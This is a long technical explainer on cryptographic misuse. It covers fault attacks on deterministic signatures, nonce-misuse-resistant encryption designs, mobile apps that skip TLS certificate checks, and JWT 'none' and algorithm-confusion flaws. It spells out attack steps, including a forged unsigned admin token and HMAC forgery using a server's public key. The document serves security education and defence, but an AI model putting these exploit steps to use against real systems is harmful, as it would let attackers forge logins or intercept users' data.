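The attacker can compute h and h′ because the signatures contain R and R′. Working modulo 23 with a = 7, r = 5, h = 4 and h′ = 9, the device outputs S = 33 = 10 and S′ = 68 = 22. The attacker divides S′ − S = 12 by h′ − h = 5 and gets a = 7, because 5 × 7 = 35, which is 12 modulo 23. This is the same calculation as in the PlayStation 3 attack, with a hardware fault in place of the second message. If r were random, it would differ between the two signatures and the subtraction wouldn't cancel it.

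Kudelski Security's *How to defeat Ed25519 and EdDSA using faults* (2017) describes an attack that exploits this determinism. In *Attacking Deterministic Signature Schemes Using Fault Attacks* (2018), Poddebniak, Somorovsky and colleagues presented practical scenarios using Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells, so an attacker may not need to touch the device. They found that TLS, SSH and IPsec, a protocol for encrypted network links, were not vulnerable. The data signed in these protocols include fresh random values, so a server practically never signs the same message twice.

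Hedged signatures restore some randomness by deriving the secret number from the private key, the message and a fresh random value. If the random number generator works, two signatures on the same message have different secret numbers and the fault attack fails. If the generator breaks and returns a constant, the signature is as safe as a deterministic one. Pornin had already described a variant that accepts extra input, and noted that a simple counter would be enough.

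*Hedged ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures* (Preuß Mattsson, Thormarker and Ruohomaa, 2025) proposed amending the specifications of both schemes to recommend hedging wherever faults or side channels are a concern. The draft expired in September 2025. An earlier IRTF version notes that NIST also warns about these attacks, but says deterministic ECDSA may be desirable for devices without good randomness. The same version adds that deterministic secret numbers are unsafe when several parties sign jointly, because a dishonest participant can restart the process with a different contribution, which changes h while an honest participant's r stays the same.

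### What misuse-resistant encryption promises

A counter prevents repeated nonces only if it never goes backward. Restoring a virtual machine can set its counter back to an earlier value, and servers that share a key may not share a counter. For such cases, cryptographers have designed encryption that stays almost fully secure when a nonce repeats.

Rogaway's 2002 definition considered only attackers who never repeat a nonce. *Deterministic Authenticated-Encryption* (Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2007, the full version of a 2006 paper) dropped that restriction. Its attacker has two black boxes, one for encryption and one for decryption. Either both boxes run the real algorithm with a random key, or both are fake, with the encryption box returning random bits and the decryption box rejecting everything. As in Rogaway's definition, the advantage measures how well the attacker can tell the real boxes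 from the fake ones.

The attacker may repeat nonces freely, but it may not repeat an entire encryption query (the same nonce, associated data and message) or ask for the decryption of a ciphertext the encryption box has already produced, because either would let it win trivially. An algorithm is misuse-resistant if every attacker with realistic resources has only a tiny advantage.

AES-GCM fails this test when the attacker encrypts two messages M and M′ under one nonce and XORs the ciphertexts. With the real box, the result is always M ⊕ M′, which random bits almost never produce, so the advantage is close to 1. According to Rogaway and Shrimpton, every authenticated encryption scheme proposed up to that time also failed when a nonce was repeated.

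With a misuse-resistant algorithm, a repeated nonce reveals only whether two messages and their associated data are identical. No deterministic algorithm can hide this, because the same inputs always give the same output. But if a voting machine encrypts each vote as a single letter and always uses the same nonce, anyone who knows how one person voted can pick out everybody who voted the same way.

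### The SIV construction

Rogaway and Shrimpton started from the problem of encrypting cryptographic keys without a nonce, close to what Samsung's Keymaster had to do. Their solution, SIV (for "synthetic IV"), calculates the IV from the message. It uses two keys:

1. With the first key, apply a keyed function F to the nonce, the associated data and the message. The result is a 128-bit value V.
2. With the second key, encrypt the message in counter mode, starting the counter at V.
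3. Send V followed by the ciphertext.

The receiver decrypts the ciphertext, applies F to the result and rejects the message if the output isn't V. V therefore serves as both IV and authentication tag.

F is a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, so changing a single bit of the message gives an unrelated V and a different keystream. A forger who alters the ciphertext changes the decrypted plaintext and can't predict the matching V, so each attempt has about a 1 in 2^128 chance of success. Developers can also leave out the nonce, as in the AES version in the RFC Editor's *Synthetic Initialization Vector (SIV) Authenticated Encryption Using the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, but identical messages are then always recognisable.

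The main drawback is that the sender has to read the whole message twice, first to compute V and then to encrypt it. So a program can't start sending a long recording while it is still being made. Every misuse-resistant algorithm has this problem. If the start of the ciphertext didn't depend on the end of the message, two messages with the same nonce and opening would produce ciphertexts that began alike, and an attacker would notice.

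SIV also has a usage limit. Much as with AES-GCM, its proven security declines as σ²/2^128 grows, where σ is the total number of blocks processed under one key. Keeping the attacker's advantage below 2^-32 limits each key to about 2^48 blocks, or 4.5 petabytes.

### AES-GCM-SIV

AES-GCM-SIV applies this idea using the parts of AES-GCM, so it can use the same processor instructions. Gueron, Langley and Lindell (2019), in *AES-GCM-SIV*, specify it in RFC 8452. With a 128-bit main key, encryption works as follows:

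1. Use the main key to encrypt four blocks, each made of the nonce and a counter from 0 to 3. Keep half of each result. The first two halves form an authentication key and the other two an encryption key, both for this nonce only.
2. With the authentication key, compute a polynomial hash of the associated data, the plaintext and their lengths. AES-GCM's hash covers the ciphertext instead.
3. XOR the nonce into the hash, set one particular bit to 0, and encrypt the result with the encryption key. This gives the tag.
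4. Take the tag, set the same bit to 1, and use the result as the first counter block. Encrypt the plaintext in counter mode with the encryption key.
5. Send the ciphertext followed by the tag.

Fixing that bit means AES never receives the same input for a tag as for a keystream block. In the specification's worked example, the message "Hello world" has the tag 4FBCDEB7…, which produces a keystream starting with 15 51 F2 C1 78. XORing this with the codes for "Hello", 48 65 6C 6C 6F, gives the first five bytes of ciphertext, 5D 34 9E AD 17.

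If the sender uses the nonce again for "Hello there", step 1 gives the same two keys, but the hash, tag and keystream are all different. XORing the two ciphertexts therefore no longer cancels the keystream. The forbidden attack also fails, because AES encrypts the polynomial's value and the attacker never gets an equation to solve for the authentication key.

Repeated nonces do reduce the amount of data that one key can safely protect, but gradually. For messages of up to 16 kibibytes and an attacker's advantage of at most 2^-32, Gueron and colleagues allow 2^61 messages if no nonce occurs more than 256 times, and 2^57 if some occur 1,024 times. Four times as many repeats therefore reduce the number of messages by a factor of 16. With random nonces, a key can protect 2^64 messages of up to 128 kibibytes. An earlier version, GCM-SIV, didn't derive new keys for each nonce and was limited to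 2^32 messages, according to *AES-GCM-SIV: Specification and Analysis* (2017).

Gueron and colleagues estimate that encryption runs at about two thirds of AES-GCM's speed and decrypting messages longer than a couple of kilobytes is only about 5% slower. The extra key derivation matters more for short messages on small devices. A one-block message takes six AES operations instead of two, while a 1,500-byte packet takes 99 instead of 95.

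Decryption also adds a new condition. The receiver can check the tag only after recovering the plaintext, and must not pass any of it on until the check succeeds. Gueron and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to release the plaintext early if a device lacks the memory to hold a large message. An attacker could then feed altered data to the rest of the program. AES-GCM carries less of this risk because software usually checks the tag before or during decryption.

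### Longer nonces

Applications that pick AES-GCM nonces at random can switch to XAES-256-GCM, which accepts longer ones. Valsorda (2024) designed it partly for the standard library of the Go programming language and describes it in *XAES-256-GCM*. The scheme splits a 192-bit nonce in half and combines the first half with the main key to derive a new 256-bit key. It then runs ordinary AES-GCM with that key and the second half as the nonce. This adds at most three AES operations per message, plus the preparation of the new key.

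Two messages clash only if all 192 bits match. Among Q random nonces, the chance of this is about Q²/2^193. Setting it equal to 2^-32, NIST's cap for AES-GCM, gives

Q = 2^((193 − 32)/2) = 2^80.5

The same cap allows only 2^32.5 messages with 96-bit nonces. A system that encrypted a billion messages a second would reach that limit in six seconds and the higher limit in about 54 million years.

Gueron (2026), in *Double Nonce Derive Key AES-GCM (DNDK-GCM)*, splits a 24-byte nonce in two. The first 15 bytes help derive the key, and the other nine, padded with zeros, become the AES-GCM nonce. The chance that any three of 2^64 messages share a derived key is below 2^-50, so in practice each key encrypts one or two messages and stays within its usage limits. DNDK-GCM can also add a 32-byte value that ties a ciphertext to one key. AES-GCM lacks this property, called key commitment, so an attacker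 can construct a ciphertext that decrypts successfully under two different keys.

NIST is considering a larger change. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) asked whether the revised GCM standard should include key derivation of this kind, a version of GCM for a cipher with 256-bit blocks, or both. By June 2026, NIST had a proposal for the 256-bit-block version, called wGCM. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) suggests a 192-bit nonce and asks whether 2^64 messages per key would be enough.

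| Design | Random nonce | Messages per key | Chance of a repeat at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM | 96 bits | 2^32 | 2^-33 |
| XAES-256-GCM | 192 bits | 2^80 | 2^-33 |
| DNDK-GCM | 192 bits | 2^64 | 2^-65 |
| wGCM (proposed) | 192 bits | 2^64 | 2^-65 |

NIST also asked how wGCM should compute its tags. Running two copies of the existing 128-bit hash would be faster than using a new 256-bit hash, but would require much stricter limits on the amount of data. Comments closed on 31 July 2026, before NIST had written a draft of the standard.

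Long nonces prevent accidental repeats only if the random number generator works. A generator that returns the same 192 bits every time is as bad as one that returns the same 96 bits. An isolated repeat does less damage, however, because the exposed value H belongs to a derived key that few if any other messages use.

*Galois Counter Mode with Strong Secure Tags (GCM-SST)* (Campagna, Maximov and Preuß Mattsson, 2026) specifies a rival design that similarly limits the damage from a repeated nonce by deriving new tag secrets for each nonce. A repeat still exposes the XOR of the two messages. The specification bans random nonces. 3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks, has already standardised GCM-SST for three ciphers. Ericsson, where Preuß Mattsson works, recommended GCM-SST to NIST in the mailing-list thread *Planned revision of NIST SP 800-38D* (Dworkin, 2025) and asked NIST to forbid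 random nonces under a fixed key.

### Why AES-GCM is still the default

The most widely used of these protections are those that developers get by default. Every TLS 1.3 connection derives its nonces from the record number, and TLS, SSH and IPsec all support EdDSA. The OpenSSL 3.4.0 source code, as reproduced on Rust Digger, includes Pornin's method for ECDSA.

Misuse-resistant encryption and long nonces have spread less, though good figures are scarce. The index page for RustCrypto's *AES-GCM-SIV* (2022), a library for the Rust programming language, shows about 190,000 downloads a month. Of the 706 packages that depend on it, only 43 do so directly, and automated builds probably account for many of the downloads. The password manager Bitwarden includes XAES-256-GCM in its developer kit. Bitwarden's *Module xaes_256_gcm* notes that the algorithm is neither misuse-resistant nor key-committing.

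AES-GCM is already widely available. In *I want XAES-256-GCM/11* (2023), Valsorda gives two main reasons to use it. Most processors support it in hardware, which makes it faster than the alternatives, and it can comply with FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic products. XAES-256-GCM can also meet that standard because all its components are NIST-approved. Valsorda writes that developers who don't need compliance have several alternatives, including AES-GCM-SIV.

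NIST has no plans to make GCM misuse-resistant, because such a variant might be much slower. It intends to meet this need with an "accordion mode", a separate design that would encrypt a message of any length as if it were one large block. Until that mode is available, developers who need both NIST approval and safety under repeated nonces have few options. This hardly matters for protocols with a reliable counter, such as TLS 1.3, but it matters more for stored data and for keys that several machines share, where a developer has to recognise the danger of repeated nonces before looking for an algorithm that tolerates them.

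## Certificate checks switched off in apps and other non-browser clients

Misuse-resistant encryption can't protect a program that has agreed on a key with an attacker. In TLS, the client (the app or other program that opens the connection) prevents this by checking the server's certificate. Modern web browsers check it properly, but many other programs skip part or all of the check, so their connections are encrypted but could be to anyone.

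### What the client has to check

Suppose a banking app connects to bank.example. The server replies with its certificate, and the app has to check three things:

1. The chain: an authority that the phone already trusts must have signed the certificate, either directly or through a series of authorities that vouch for one another.
2. The dates: the certificate must be in force and not expired.
3. The name: the certificate must be for bank.example and not for some other site.

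An attacker who runs the Wi-Fi in a café can exploit an app that skips one of these checks:

1. When the phone asks for the network address of bank.example, the attacker gives it the address of their own computer.
2. The app connects there, and the attacker presents a certificate for a key pair that they control.
3. If the app accepts the certificate, it agrees on an encryption key with the attacker.
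4. The attacker opens a second, normal connection to the real bank and passes the traffic along, reading the password and changing whatever they like on the way.

The missing check determines which certificate works in step 2:

| Missing check | Certificate the attacker presents | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | One they signed themselves, with the bank's name on it | Free software |
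| Name | A genuine one for a domain of their own | A registered domain |
| Dates | The bank's own expired certificate | The matching private key, which they must have stolen |

Both connections in step 4 use strong encryption, so inspecting the traffic doesn't reveal the missing certificate check. One developer of a vulnerable app, interviewed by Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013) for *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, had connected a phone to a laptop's Wi-Fi hotspot and examined the packets with the network analyser Wireshark. The developer found no readable text and concluded, "So I really cannot see what the problem is here." This test would catch an app that doesn't encrypt, but the developer would have had to impersonate the server to catch a missing certificate check.

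### Payment software and the cURL option

Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, tested programs other than browsers, including payment kits for online shops, cloud storage clients, instant messengers and mobile apps. They redirected each program's connections to their own server, which presented three certificates. Two were self-signed, so no authority had vouched for them; one of these had the right name and the other a wrong name. The third was a genuine certificate for a different domain, AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. If a program connected anyway, they studied its code to find out why.

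Most of the TLS libraries worked as documented, but the programs called them incorrectly. The best-known case involves cURL, a popular library for fetching data from servers, which has two similar-looking options. VERIFYPEER takes true or false and turns the chain check on or off. VERIFYHOST takes a number and controls the name check. Its default value, 2, requires the name on the certificate to match the server's, while 1 only requires the certificate to contain any name.

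Amazon's payment kit for the programming language PHP set both options to "true", which silently became 1 for VERIFYHOST. The kit would therefore have sent customers' payment details to anyone with a genuine certificate for any domain. The name check would have worked if Amazon's developers had left VERIFYHOST at its default.

PayPal made the same mistake while correcting a worse one. An earlier version of one of its kits set both options to "false", and an April 2012 update changed both to "true". Georgiev and colleagues called cURL's interface "almost perversely bad". Stenberg (2012), who maintains cURL, called this a "charming remark" in a mailing-list reply and assumed it was based entirely on one option having three values instead of two.

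Other libraries had traps of their own:

| Software | What went wrong | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trillian, an instant messenger | It never asked the OpenSSL library for the result of the check | Any certificate |
| Lynx, a text-only browser | It looked for errors only if the GnuTLS library returned a negative number, but GnuTLS returns 0 for an untrusted signer | Self-signed certificates with the right name |
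| Apache Libcloud, for managing cloud services | It searched for the certificate's name anywhere within the server's name | A certificate for oogle.com from a server claiming to be google.com |
| Chase's banking app for Android | Its replacement for the standard check returned before doing the real work | Certificates signed by anyone |

Some developers inherited the flaw from code they hadn't written. One of Java's standard functions for opening TLS connections checks the name only if the caller fills in a certain field. Otherwise it skips the check without an error. The warning about this was deep inside a reference guide. Version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a widely used library, called the function without adding a name check. XFire, a toolkit for web services, used HttpClient, and Amazon's Java tools for controlling rented servers used XFire. HttpClient's developers fixed the problem in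 version 4, but years later XFire and similar toolkits still came with version 3.

Georgiev and colleagues advise developers to set every security option explicitly, because a library's defaults can change. This advice is odd given the Amazon and PayPal cases, where developers broke a safe default by setting it explicitly. Their other main suggestion is to test every program with bad certificates, which would have caught nearly all these flaws.

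### How many mobile apps were vulnerable

Georgiev and colleagues describe programs that failed but don't count those that passed, so their work can't show how common the problem was. Also in 2012, Fahl and colleagues scanned the code of 13,500 popular free Android apps from Google's store. They found 1,074 apps, or 8%, with code that accepted every certificate or every name. A scan can't show whether an app ever runs such code, so they also examined some apps in detail. The apps they confirmed as vulnerable had between 40 million and 185 million users in total.

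Apple reviews the code of every iPhone app before it goes on sale. In a 2013 paper, Fahl and colleagues tested whether this helped by installing 1,009 popular free apps on an iPhone and attacking their connections. Despite the review, 98 of the 697 apps that used TLS (14%) leaked sensitive information, including login details, bank account data, emails and chat messages.

The other 599 apps resisted the attack, but only 58 of them told the user that something was wrong with the certificate. Another 254 showed a misleading message, for instance that the password was wrong or the internet connection was down, and 287 hung, crashed or did nothing.

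Most of the faulty Android code was unnecessary, because 97.1% of the servers that the 1,074 apps contacted had valid certificates, which the standard check would have accepted. Fahl and colleagues also sorted 3,464 pieces of code that Android developers had written to replace the standard chain check. Of these, 3,098 accepted every certificate and only 71 made the check stricter. Another 263 checked only the expiry date, which an attacker can set to anything on a self-signed certificate.

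### Why developers turned the checks off

Fahl and colleagues contacted 78 developers of vulnerable Android and iPhone apps. Half replied, and 14 agreed to an interview. Those 14 are a small group and probably more conscientious than average, but they gave specific explanations.

Five of the 14 had turned off the check during development because their test servers used self-signed certificates, which the standard check correctly rejects. They wrote code that accepted every certificate, or copied it from an online forum, and forgot to remove it before releasing the app. Others used self-signed certificates in the finished product. One chose them because they were free, and said the forum had described the pasted code only as a way to make such certificates work. Another had a client whose certificate came from an authority that Android didn't recognise.

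Some developers knew about the risk but had customers who insisted on self-signed certificates. One developer, whose app connected to users' blogs, pointed out that Android had no ready-made certificate warning. Accepting every certificate was much easier than writing a warning, so the app exposed all its users for the sake of the few whose blogs had self-signed certificates.

Several iPhone developers had trusted a framework, a package of ready-made code for building apps. One framework, Titanium, produced correct certificate checks for Android but turned them off for iPhones. One developer who used it ran security audits of their apps, but the audits didn't cover these checks.

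Explaining the problem didn't always lead to a fix. One company started checking the name on the certificate but still accepted self-signed certificates, on which an attacker can write any name. The makers of a banking app needed two attempts to get the fix right, even though Fahl and colleagues had sent them the code. Three months after the warnings, 21 of the 78 developers had fixed their apps, 51 had not, and six apps were no longer available. Nine of the 21 repaired apps came from developers the researchers had helped directly.

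### Android's network settings

Fahl and colleagues concluded that app developers shouldn't write certificate checks. They built a version of Android in which the operating system always ran the check and developers could adjust it only through a settings file. A developer who needed self-signed certificates for testing could turn off the check on their own phone without affecting anyone else's. All 14 interviewees said this would meet their needs, and it covered every use that Fahl and colleagues had found in the 13,500 apps.

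Google adopted a milder form of this idea in August 2016 with Android 7. Its Network Security Configuration is a file in which developers can, among other things:

- trust extra authorities in test versions only, since Google Play, Google's app store, won't publish an app marked as a test version
- "pin" a site, so that the app accepts only specified certificates or authorities for it
- allow or forbid plain HTTP, which has no encryption or certificates

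Android 7 also stopped apps from trusting certificate authorities that the user had added, unless the developer allowed it. This protects users whom an attacker has tricked into installing a false authority. Android 9, released in August 2018, blocked plain HTTP by default.

But Google left the old programming functions in place, so developers could still write code that accepted any certificate, and in some cases that code overrode the settings file. To catch such code, Google announced in 2016 and 2017 that Google Play would reject apps with unsafe chain checks, unsafe name checks, or embedded web pages that ignored certificate errors.

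In *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2021) examined how developers used the new file. Of 1,335,322 free apps on Google Play, 99,212 had custom settings, and in 88.87% of those, the settings made the app less secure than the defaults. Only 0.67% pinned a certificate. Another 8.67% restored trust in authorities added by the user, as Google's own Gmail app had done in 2019.

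The figure of 88.87% overstates the damage. Almost all these apps had simply allowed plain HTTP again, which matters only if they use it for something sensitive. They most often allowed it for 127.0.0.1 and localhost, which both refer to the phone itself.

Oltrogge and colleagues intercepted the traffic of 40 apps that had allowed HTTP. Of 20 chosen at random, 13 sent user data unencrypted. This was mostly advertising and tracking data, but a smart-home app and a school app sent usernames and passwords. Of the other 20, chosen because they seemed likely to handle sensitive data, 11 sent login details.

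Oltrogge and colleagues found working encrypted connections for 8,935 apps, about a quarter of those that had allowed HTTP for particular sites. They say that allowing HTTP was usually unnecessary because the servers often supported encryption, but their figures suggest that this was true only some of the time.

Many developers seem not to have understood the file. In 1,310 apps, they had entered a full web address where only a site's name is valid, and Android ignored the setting without an error message. Developers of another 1,609 apps had pasted in an example from the instructions for MoPub, an advertising library. It allowed HTTP everywhere except on example.com, a placeholder they had not replaced.

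The option for test versions was more successful. It appeared in 10,085 apps, and their developers had less need for code that accepted every certificate, which people used to forget to remove. However, 41 apps included a traffic-interception tool's certificate in their ordinary settings, which also applied to the public version.

Google Play's screening blocked only two of the 18 kinds of faulty code that Oltrogge and colleagues submitted in apps. One was a web page component that ignored every certificate error, and the other was an old version of ACRA, a crash-reporting library in which Georgiev and colleagues had found a faulty check in 2012. Google Play accepted a certificate chain check that did nothing, even when it was named "TrustAllTrustManager". It also accepted the web page component once the researchers wrapped the faulty code in a simple on-off switch for testing. The researchers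 withdrew each accepted app immediately, and nobody installed any of them.

They also scanned 15,000 apps and found faulty checking code in 5,511, or 37%. They used a different scanner from the one used in 2012, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the problem had become more than four times as common. Neither scanner could detect whether an app ever ran the code.

### Interception tests in 2025

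Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Okara*, avoided that uncertainty by attacking live connections. In April 2025 they ran 37,349 popular apps and presented each with a certificate from an untrusted authority and, in a separate test, a genuine certificate for the wrong name. They could intercept at least one connection in 8,374 apps, or 22%. This average conceals a huge difference between the two stores they sampled:

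| Store | Apps tested | Apps with an interceptable connection |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 17,512 | 3.19% |
| AppChina, a Chinese store | 19,837 | 39.40% |

Apps from both stores can use Android's settings file, so the file alone can't explain the gap. Google Play's screening may explain some of it, though the screening did poorly in Oltrogge's tests. The store's rule that apps must be built for recent versions of Android, which have stricter defaults, may also contribute. The stores also attract different developers.

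The true shares are probably higher because the testing program tapped the screen at random, which may never trigger the most sensitive connections in an app that needs a login or a purchase. In trials on 100 apps, random tapping missed 26% to 42% of the vulnerable apps that the researchers had found by hand.

Newer versions of TLS don't solve this problem, because they still rely on the client to check the certificate. About 79% of the connections that Yang and colleagues could intercept used TLS 1.3.

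In a typical vulnerable app, only about a tenth of the connections were open to attack. To see what those connections carried, Yang and colleagues manually logged in, shopped and paid in 100 popular vulnerable apps, half from each store. They could intercept login traffic in 39 apps and payments in 13. In 27, they could intercept code the app was downloading, such as an update, which could let an attacker run their own code on the phone.

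The flaws can also go unfixed for years. Yang and colleagues tested older versions of 100 vulnerable apps, going back up to five years. The median app had been vulnerable for 1,384 days, and only 13% had ever been free of the flaw after it first appeared. Because they started from apps already known to be vulnerable, they would have missed many developers who fixed the problem quickly.

The researchers traced 41% of the vulnerabilities to third-party libraries. Some libraries can also weaken connections they don't handle, because Android lets any code in an app replace the default certificate check for the whole app. *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation* (2024) calls this "validation hijacking" and reports that it is widespread in popular Android apps. A developer who relies on Android's standard check for the login page can therefore lose it by adding a library for an unrelated purpose.

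## JSON Web Tokens that let the attacker choose the algorithm

A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a short piece of signed text that a website gives a user at login. The user's browser or app sends it back with every later request to prove who the user is, and the signature is meant to stop users from putting somebody else's name on it. This works only if the server fixes in advance the algorithm and kind of key it will use to verify tokens. Developers can easily break this condition because each token includes the name of its algorithm, and a server that uses whichever algorithm is named there lets the sender choose how the token is checked.

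### What a token contains

Suppose a server signs its tokens with RSA, an older public-key signature scheme. A token for the user Alice has three parts, separated by dots:

| Part | Content | As written in the token |
|---|---|---|
| Header | {"alg":"RS256"} | eyJhbGciOiJSUzI1NiJ9 |
| Claims | {"user":"alice"} | eyJ1c2VyIjoiYWxpY2UifQ |
| Signature | RSA signature on the first two parts | 342 characters |

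The last column is in base64url, a way of writing any data with letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. The encoding uses no key, so anyone can decode a token, edit it and encode it again. "RS256" stands for RSA with the hash function SHA-256. Another common choice, HS256, is HMAC with SHA-256, which uses the same secret key to create and check the signature.

A server that uses the algorithm named in a token's header has to read that name before it can verify the token, so an attacker could have written the name.

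### Unsigned tokens

The JWT standard includes an algorithm called "none", which leaves the token unsigned and was intended for data that something else already protects. Securitum's *JWT (JSON Web Token) (in)security* quotes the rule that every library must support two algorithms, HS256 and "none". The standards also forbid libraries to accept unsigned tokens by default (Madden 2026, *JOSE*), but some libraries accepted them anyway.

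To log in as the administrator of such a site, Alice edits her token:

1. She changes the header to {"alg":"none"}, which is eyJhbGciOiJub25lIn0 in base64url.
2. She changes the claims to {"user":"admin"}, or eyJ1c2VyIjoiYWRtaW4ifQ.
3. She deletes the signature but keeps the dot in front of it.

The result is

eyJhbGciOiJub25lIn0.eyJ1c2VyIjoiYWRtaW4ifQ.

The faulty library reads "none", checks nothing and reports that the token is valid. Alice needed no key and no knowledge of cryptography.

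### A public key used as a secret

Libraries can block this attack by rejecting "none" whenever the server supplies a key. But the attacker can still choose between the real algorithms. Many libraries had a verification function with two inputs:

`verify(token, key)`

A server that uses HMAC passes its secret key to this function, and a server that uses RSA passes its public key. The library decides what to do with the key by reading the token's header. Alice can exploit this on the RSA server, in what is known as algorithm confusion:

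1. She gets a copy of the server's public key, which is no secret.
2. She writes the header {"alg":"HS256"}, or eyJhbGciOiJIUzI1NiJ9, followed by the administrator's claims.
3. She computes the HMAC of these two parts, with the text of the public key as the secret key, and attaches it as the signature.

The server calls `verify(token, publicKey)` as usual. The library reads "HS256", computes the HMAC with the public key, gets the same value as Alice and accepts the token. Alice's copy of the key must match the server's exactly, including line breaks, so she may have to try several formats.

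HMAC is secure only with a secret key, and the server used a public one, so neither RSA nor HMAC failed. Rogaway warned in 2002 that using one key in two mechanisms is dangerous, though here the server's developers never intended to use the second mechanism.

The attack fails if the server names the algorithm itself:

`verify(token, "RS256", key)`

The library now rejects Alice's token because its header doesn't match. With the two-input function, careful developers could meet the condition only if they knew about the attack and inspected the header themselves before calling the library.

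Some servers need to accept more than one algorithm, for instance while they switch from one to another. They can use a separate key for each algorithm and look up the key by the ID in the token's header. The attacker also controls this ID, but can use it only to pick one of the server's keys, each of which works with a single algorithm.

### The 2015 disclosure

The researcher Tim McLean described both attacks on 31 March 2015 in a post now on Chosen Plaintext (2015). He had found the two flaws in many libraries across several programming languages. The post first appeared on the blog of Auth0, a login services company that helped him contact the libraries' developers. Reaching them all was difficult, and Threatpost reproduces a message in which McLean asked anyone who had written a JWT library and hadn't heard from him to get in touch.

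Spilman (2015) alerted a public security mailing list in *Signature Bypass in several JSON Web Token Libraries (CVEs Needed?)* on the day the post appeared. Auth0's Node.js library and the Python library PyJWT already had fixes, but php-jwt and jsjwt apparently did not.

McLean recommended adding an algorithm input to the verification function, as in the second call above. He also proposed removing the algorithm field from the header, since verifiers could use the key ID to determine the algorithm. The IETF kept the field in the standards it published in May 2015.

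These flaws kept appearing. In *On The (In-)Security Of JavaScript Object Signing and Encryption*, Detering and colleagues (2017) reported six vulnerabilities in widely used libraries for JWTs and related formats. Auth0 had published McLean's warning, but its own login service later had a "none" flaw, according to CyberCX's *JSON Web Token Validation Bypass in Auth0 Authentication API*. Its Node.js library had another in 2022. AhnLab's *The Shadow of JWT-Based Authentication* explains that the library fell back on "none" if the developer didn't specify an algorithm.

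Madden cites a website that counts the days since the last "none" vulnerability and lists 17 reports. He names ten from 2017 to 2023, three of them rated critical. One of the three, in Microsoft's SharePoint Server, let attackers become administrators by using a forged token.

### RFC 8725 and its revision

The IETF published its official advice, *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020), as RFC 8725 in February 2020. It requires libraries to let the caller list the permitted algorithms and to use no others. It also requires that each key be used with exactly one algorithm, and that the software check this every time it uses the key.

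The second rule matters because a list of permitted algorithms doesn't help if it includes too many. A server that permits both RS256 and HS256 and uses the same public key for both is still open to algorithm confusion.

Sheffer, Hardt and Jones are now revising the document. Their draft, *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (2026), describes a failed defence in which applications blocked the word "none" but ignored capitalisation when they later read the algorithm's name. An attacker could write "noNE", which got past the block but still turned off the signature check. The draft therefore advises libraries to list the algorithms they allow rather than those they forbid.

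The draft revision of RFC 8725 is also stricter about unsigned tokens. The 2020 version called the "none" algorithm "perfectly acceptable" if something else, such as TLS, protected the token, and said libraries "should not" accept it unless the caller asked. The draft drops the first statement and changes "should not" to "must not". Madden's separate draft would deprecate "none". He argues that it has few legitimate uses and that all of them have alternatives. As of late August 2026, the RFC 8725 revision was in the last stages of IETF review.

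### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The most systematic test of JWT libraries suggests that the classic flaws have become fairly rare. In *Token Time Bomb*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 100,000 machine-generated tokens to 43 libraries in 10 programming languages. They looked for tokens that some libraries accepted and others rejected, and for tokens that took unusual amounts of memory or processing time.

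They found 31 new vulnerabilities, 23 of which allowed an attacker to overload a server but not to forge a token. Two were algorithm confusion flaws, in the libraries LibJWT and cpp-jwt. None of the 31 involved a library simply accepting an unsigned token, but AhnLab mentions a 2025 report of this "none" flaw in the Python library python-jose.

JWTs can be encrypted as well as signed, and two other libraries treated successful decryption as proof of a valid signature. An attacker could encrypt {"user":"admin"} with the server's public key, and the library would decrypt the token with the private key and report success. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, so successful decryption doesn't show who wrote the token. The revision of RFC 8725 warns about this.

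A similar flaw became public in March 2026 in pac4j-jwt, a Java library that could handle a signed token inside an encrypted one. CodeAnt AI, which found the flaw, explains in *CVE-2026-29000* that if the library found no signed token after decryption, it skipped verification but still accepted the claims. An attacker only had to encrypt an unsigned token with the server's public key. RFC 8725 had warned in 2020 that some libraries didn't always check the inner signature.

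Other recent flaws involve the JSON format in which servers often publish their public keys. Each key has an optional field for its algorithm, and many servers leave it out. When the field was missing, Hono, a framework for building web applications, used the algorithm named in the token's header, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-22818*. Devansh, who found this flaw, also reported in *HonoJS JWT/JWKS Algorithm Confusion* that another part of Hono assumed HS256 if the developer didn't choose an algorithm. Hono fixed both problems in January 2026. Developers must now specify the algorithm, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22817*, so Hono no longer falls back on a risky default.

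LibJWT had a worse flaw involving the same missing field. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44699*, versions 3.0.0 to 3.3.2 accepted an RSA key for an HS256 token but computed the HMAC with an empty key, so the attacker didn't even need the public key. This affected applications that took the algorithm from the token's header, so neither the library nor those applications followed RFC 8725. The flaw became public in May 2026, after Yang and colleagues had already found algorithm confusion in an older version of LibJWT.

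PyJWT, one of the libraries fixed because of McLean's disclosure, had a narrower problem. GitHub's *GHSA-XGMM-8J9V-C9WX* (2026) explains that an attacker could use a public key as an HMAC secret if the developer had allowed both HMAC and public-key algorithms and passed the key as raw JSON text. PyJWT's documentation advises against both practices, but version 2.13.0 fixed the flaw, which protects developers who haven't read the documentation.

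### Should tokens name their algorithm?

Some critics think the standard itself should be abandoned. The software company Paragon Initiative Enterprises (2018) wrote that "ciphersuite agility is harmful", meaning that a protocol shouldn't let its users mix and match algorithms, because attackers can push them towards a weak one. It designed an alternative called PASETO, in which each version has one fixed set of algorithms, with no equivalent of "none". For example, a token that starts with "v4.public" always has an Ed25519 signature, and one that starts with "v4.local" is always encrypted with a shared secret key.

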